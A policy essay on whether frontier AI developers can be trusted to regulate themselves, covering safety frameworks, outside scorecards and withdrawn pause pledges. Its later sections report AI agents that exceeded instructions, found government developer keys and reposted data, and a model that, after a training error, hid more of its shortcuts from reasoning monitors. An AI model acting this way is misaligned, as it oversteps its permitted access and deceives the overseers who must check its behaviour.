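Competition does make AI safer in some ways. Trout gives the example of hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. A company that reduces them gains business because customers notice the improvement. But customers don't notice when a developer lowers the chance of a rare catastrophe, and that work takes money and researchers away from products they do notice. Trout works for an AI insurer and so has an interest in concluding that markets neglect such risks, but the same reasoning applies to any danger that falls mainly on people other than the buyer.

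The leading companies also believe they have an enormous amount to gain. If a chief executive thinks the first company to build a vastly superior AI will shape the whole future, the company's freedom to regulate itself ten years from now is worth very little in comparison. Such a company resembles the impatient group in the earlier model, which gave in to small temptations. It may also believe the world would be safer if it built such an AI first, in which case a threat to its profits will not change its mind.

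Even well-meaning developers can add to the danger. Suppose each developer has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release. If ten developers decide independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 40 percent. Trout calls this the unilateralist's curse, and it gives developers a reason to share test results even if none of them is greedy.

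Thomas points out that a developer that loses customers through delay may also lose the investors who would have paid for the computing power to train its next model, which makes it harder to wait. Trout estimated that OpenAI's research and development cost over $5 billion in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue. Revenue has since grown greatly. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. The companies can therefore afford more testing than they could two years ago, but each month of delay now costs them more in lost sales.

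A US standards body could make all its members wait the same amount of time, but it could not bind Chinese companies. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. No regulator can recall those copies. American developers can fairly say that if they slow down, they will lose some of their lead over companies outside the agreement.

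This is a better argument against a very long pause than against careful testing. The best open-weight (downloadable) models are still some months behind, so a delay of a few weeks would not put the Americans in second place. Moonshot also gave up some ability for safety by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The new model is still far more capable of harm than the previous one, which scored 33 percent, but a Chinese company evidently can trade some ability for safety without belonging to an American body.

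### The calls for a slowdown

Company leaders have asked for help in slowing down. By July Amodei had urged a coordinated pause on frontier AI, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Hassabis's proposal that month also allowed for a coordinated slowdown. In September Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their own systems could endanger humanity, which made the case for a coordinated slowdown more urgent.

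OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. These changes are useful, and OpenAI accepted some disadvantage to make them.

The pace of releases did not noticeably change. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. OpenAI had paused to repair its own security rather than to get other companies to hold back too.

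A leader who offers to stop if everyone else stops gives up nothing until they agree, so sceptics can doubt that the calls were sincere. The November releases do not resolve that doubt, because a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would also keep going until it had one. Support for a specific law is better evidence of sincerity. Amodei's proposed federal agency would restrict Anthropic along with everyone else if Congress created it.

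### How far AI resembles nuclear power

| | US chemicals in the 1990s | US nuclear power after 1979 | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 1,500, with 130 to 160 in the programme | Every operator, 26 by about 2010 | A handful in the United States, with rivals in China |
| Competition | Ordinary | Weak | Intense |
| Who checks safety | The company itself until 2005 | INPO's teams and a federal regulator | The company and evaluators it invites |
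| Cost of ignoring the other companies | Little in practice | Higher premiums, loss of insurance or a report to the regulator | Little so far |
| State power | Pollution laws, but nobody enforced the programme | A regulator that could close any plant | Improvised US controls and untested EU powers |

The small number of developers would make INPO's kind of inspection practical. Like nuclear power, frontier AI needs scarce expertise to prevent rare but very large accidents. INPO had a budget of $99 million in 2010 and matched industry salaries. Developers with billions of dollars in revenue could easily pay for something similar.

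Competition is the biggest difference between the utilities and AI developers. Most American utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, and state officials set their prices to cover approved costs. A utility that spent more on safety could usually recover the money and did not lose customers to the utility in the next state. An AI developer's customers can switch to a rival within hours.

For the same reason, AI developers may not be hostages of each other to the same degree. Trout expects an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island to damage the whole industry, which is plausible if it leads to strict new laws. But a smaller disaster might mainly send one company's customers to its competitors. The government might also protect the industry from the consequences, because so many businesses and public agencies depend on it. Trout calls this charity hazard, and it would weaken the threat of regulation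 just when the public most wanted regulation.

The timing also differs, because when the utilities founded INPO, nobody could operate a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also inspected every reactor. INPO added to public regulation rather than replacing it, so it is a weak precedent for leaving AI to a private body.

Trout wants to create the same pressures before an accident by requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they own together. Its inspectors could raise a careless member's premium or refuse to cover it. But Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, and Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million. Neither amount would compensate the victims of a large biological attack. Still, if the law made insurance a condition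 of operating, a developer refused cover would have to stop at once, whatever its rivals were doing.

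## How far developers have kept their own safety promises

Frontier AI developers have made public safety promises since 2023, mostly without being legally required to. A licence to self-regulate would rely on the same kind of promises, so how well developers have kept theirs is probably the best guide to how they would use the licence.

### How a safety framework works

The basic design has changed little since the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described it in 2023. A company names a danger and decides in advance what evidence would show that a model poses it. It then promises particular safeguards for any model that reaches this threshold. It should be ready to pause development or release if those safeguards are not in place.

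Anthropic published an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. One threshold in the policy covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such a model, Anthropic promised to filter out dangerous requests and answers and to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft. It first applied these safeguards in May 2025, although it was not sure that its model had crossed the threshold.

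In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

Each company makes the important judgements itself. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the company has assessed the risks adequately. The board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. Anthropic has published eight versions of the policy, four of them in 2026. The code that doctors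 work under also changes over the years, but no doctor or hospital can rewrite it alone.

### How outsiders have scored the companies

Sixteen companies eventually signed the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House announced in July 2023. The commitments included testing models before release and protecting their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company on public evidence that it had done what it promised. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent.

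Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would also score zero, so the study measures openness as much as conduct. The study partly blames the White House, which set up no way to monitor the companies and often worded the commitments too vaguely to tell what would count as keeping them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Twenty companies eventually signed. Publishing a framework was surely the easiest of these promises to keep, but according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not done so by November 2025.

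*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The scores are low partly because AI risk management is young, but a company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would have scored 54 percent. The scores rate the companies' promises, not whether they kept them, and Stelling and colleagues found many of the commitments too vague to check.

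The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including the quality of their safety frameworks.

| | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
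|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

No company got more than a D+ for its preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

The institute admits that it often can't tell a careless company from a secretive one, and that it had to assume official reports were truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators. Two indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute, by answering its survey and by endorsing a 2025 statement against superintelligence that it organised. Small differences between grades therefore mean little. But the two cooperation indicators belong to only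 one of the six areas, so they cannot explain most of the gap between Anthropic and xAI.

The index's most important finding for self-regulation is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable alternative in place.

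### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy was the best known of these pledges. The company wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe. But passing did not show that they would help a real attacker. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether they would, and the results were also ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

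Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, and the US government had not. Some safeguards that future models might need were ones no company could put in place alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers it "currently not possible" to secure a model's weights against the most capable states.

The company mainly argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

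This is a serious argument, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause is useful mainly because it still applies when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before having to keep it. To its credit, it did so openly. It says it rejected the option of keeping the old wording and defining the future safeguards so loosely that any company could meet them.

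The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic's own plans include published safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic must then match them.

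Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is the case that worries people most. This gap may soon matter, because the policy ties "highly capable" to its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and the company now says it has met that threshold. It said so in an amended securities filing on 10 November, based on what it expects from future models.

Later versions changed less. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it wants, but every company has that freedom without promising anything. Later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This is an improvement because the chief executive no longer controls the choice.

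Anthropic's record on smaller promises is good but not perfect. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first had to meet its stricter security standard, it narrowed that standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Both changes may have been sensible, and Anthropic published them, but a company under an outside regulator would have needed permission to relax a requirement it was struggling to meet.

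Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic did not violate the policy's own terms, because they always allowed the board to change the policy. But that is a weak defence, because it would excuse withdrawing any promise.

Criticism grew in the autumn. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement in which it called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. According to The Next Web, the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

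Anthropic's February argument, that stopping alone would leave the frontier to less careful companies, is also its best answer to the statement. The *AI Safety Index* gives this some support by ranking Anthropic first. Tegmark co-founded the institute that publishes the index, but he can consistently sign the statement because the safest of nine companies may still be unsafe. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably agree more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about what it should do next.

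### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI did pause some work when its framework required it to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that in the summer of 2026 the company found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at that point. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its work for two weeks, which Fortune called the company's first pause over safety.

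The next pause came on 25 September, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions during the summer while searching US government websites. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), some agents had found developer keys for Department of Education data, and others had taken public information from the SEC's site and posted it elsewhere. The agents did not appear to have disclosed anything confidential. Within hours of the disclosure, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models until it was "confident that we have additional safeguards".

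OpenAI later attributed this pause to a different cause, the research model that had gained limited internet access, and said the pause began on 20 September. The public therefore learned of it about five days after it began.

On 28 September OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The delay came at an awkward time, the day before the company's annual developer conference (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

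OpenAI then changed its rules. It trains its frontier models offline and now automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI monitors all internal uses in which a model has access to tools. OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to document their safety measures before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks.

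These pauses are the strongest evidence that a frontier developer will give something up to keep a safety promise. But OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume, and outsiders could not check its judgment. Its framework had not prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July. By August OpenAI itself considered the framework, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Thomas wrote in April that OpenAI had responded to competition by cutting the time it spent on safety tests before release.

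### Google's training error

Google accidentally broke its own rule against penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning. Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. A model penalised for this text might learn to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October 2026, Google disclosed that a penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning during one training run. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them then rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The model also discussed shortcuts openly 61 percent less often, which might have been mistaken for success.

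Google deserves credit for publishing the figures, because outsiders would have been very unlikely to discover the error and other developers can learn from it. The error also shows that a company can sincerely adopt a rule and still break it through a mistake in its training software. In this case, the mistake made the model's misbehaviour harder to see.

### Which promises the law can enforce

Besides requiring incident reports, California's SB 53 turned some of these promises into legal duties. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with it or about catastrophic risks from their models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million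 for each violation, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every ten minutes.

A developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore lawfully withdraw a promise before acting against it, although the law forbids breaking one that is still in the framework. If Anthropic's old commitment to pause had been in a framework under SB 53, the company could lawfully have removed it by publishing the explanation it gave in February.

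Companies also choose which promises to make enforceable. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. SB 53's duty to follow the framework probably doesn't cover a promise that appears only in a company's voluntary policy.

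Vague wording is a problem even for promises the law covers, because the company writes the promise and can later benefit from its ambiguity. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with High capability in hacking, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

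New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027, and the annual audits Illinois requires should make violations easier to find. But these laws mostly let developers decide how much risk their frameworks allow, whereas under Rollin's bargain the public's informed wishes would set that limit.

### Being trusted and deserving trust

Americans trust some professions far more than others. In December 2023 the pollster Gallup asked them to rate the "honesty and ethical standards" of people in various fields. Sixty-five percent rated vets high or very high, compared with 60 percent for engineers, 56 percent for doctors, 16 percent for lawyers and 12 percent for business executives.

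In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked US adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Fifty-nine percent had little or none. So did 55 percent of the AI experts Pew surveyed separately, which suggests that ignorance alone doesn't explain the public's doubts. The public had no more faith in the alternative to self-regulation, since 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

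People still preferred rules to speed. Thomas's figure of 80 percent support for regulation matches a Gallup survey from spring 2025, in which 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. But Gallup asked about government rules for "AI safety and data security" together, so some respondents may have been thinking more about privacy than about biological weapons.

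All these polls predate the incidents of 2026, and they can't be compared exactly because Gallup asked about individuals and Pew about companies. The gap between engineers and business executives still suggests that many people might trust an AI engineer more than they trust her employer, which would help Sharma's case for licensing individuals.

But popularity is a poor test of who should regulate themselves. American lawyers still have a large part in governing their own profession, despite the 16 percent figure. Many of Harold Shipman's patients liked and trusted him. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that people should trust only those who deserve it, so more trust is the wrong goal. A developer could win more trust through advertising without making its models any safer.

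A kept promise is much better evidence that a company is trustworthy if the promise was hard to keep. Suppose trustworthy companies keep 95 percent of their easy promises and untrustworthy ones keep 90 percent. If we initially give a company a 50 percent chance of being trustworthy, seeing it keep ten easy promises should raise that chance to only about 63 percent. If trustworthy companies keep 80 percent of their hard promises and untrustworthy ones keep 20 percent, seeing it keep a single hard promise would raise the chance from 50 to 80 percent.

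Anthropic says its 2025 safeguards against biological misuse came at a reasonable cost, so they are weaker evidence of its commitment to safety than a long pause would have been. OpenAI lost more through its pauses, though it has not published how much. Commitment would be clearer if a developer held back a finished model for months while a competitor sold one just as good, and let outsiders see the evidence behind its decision.
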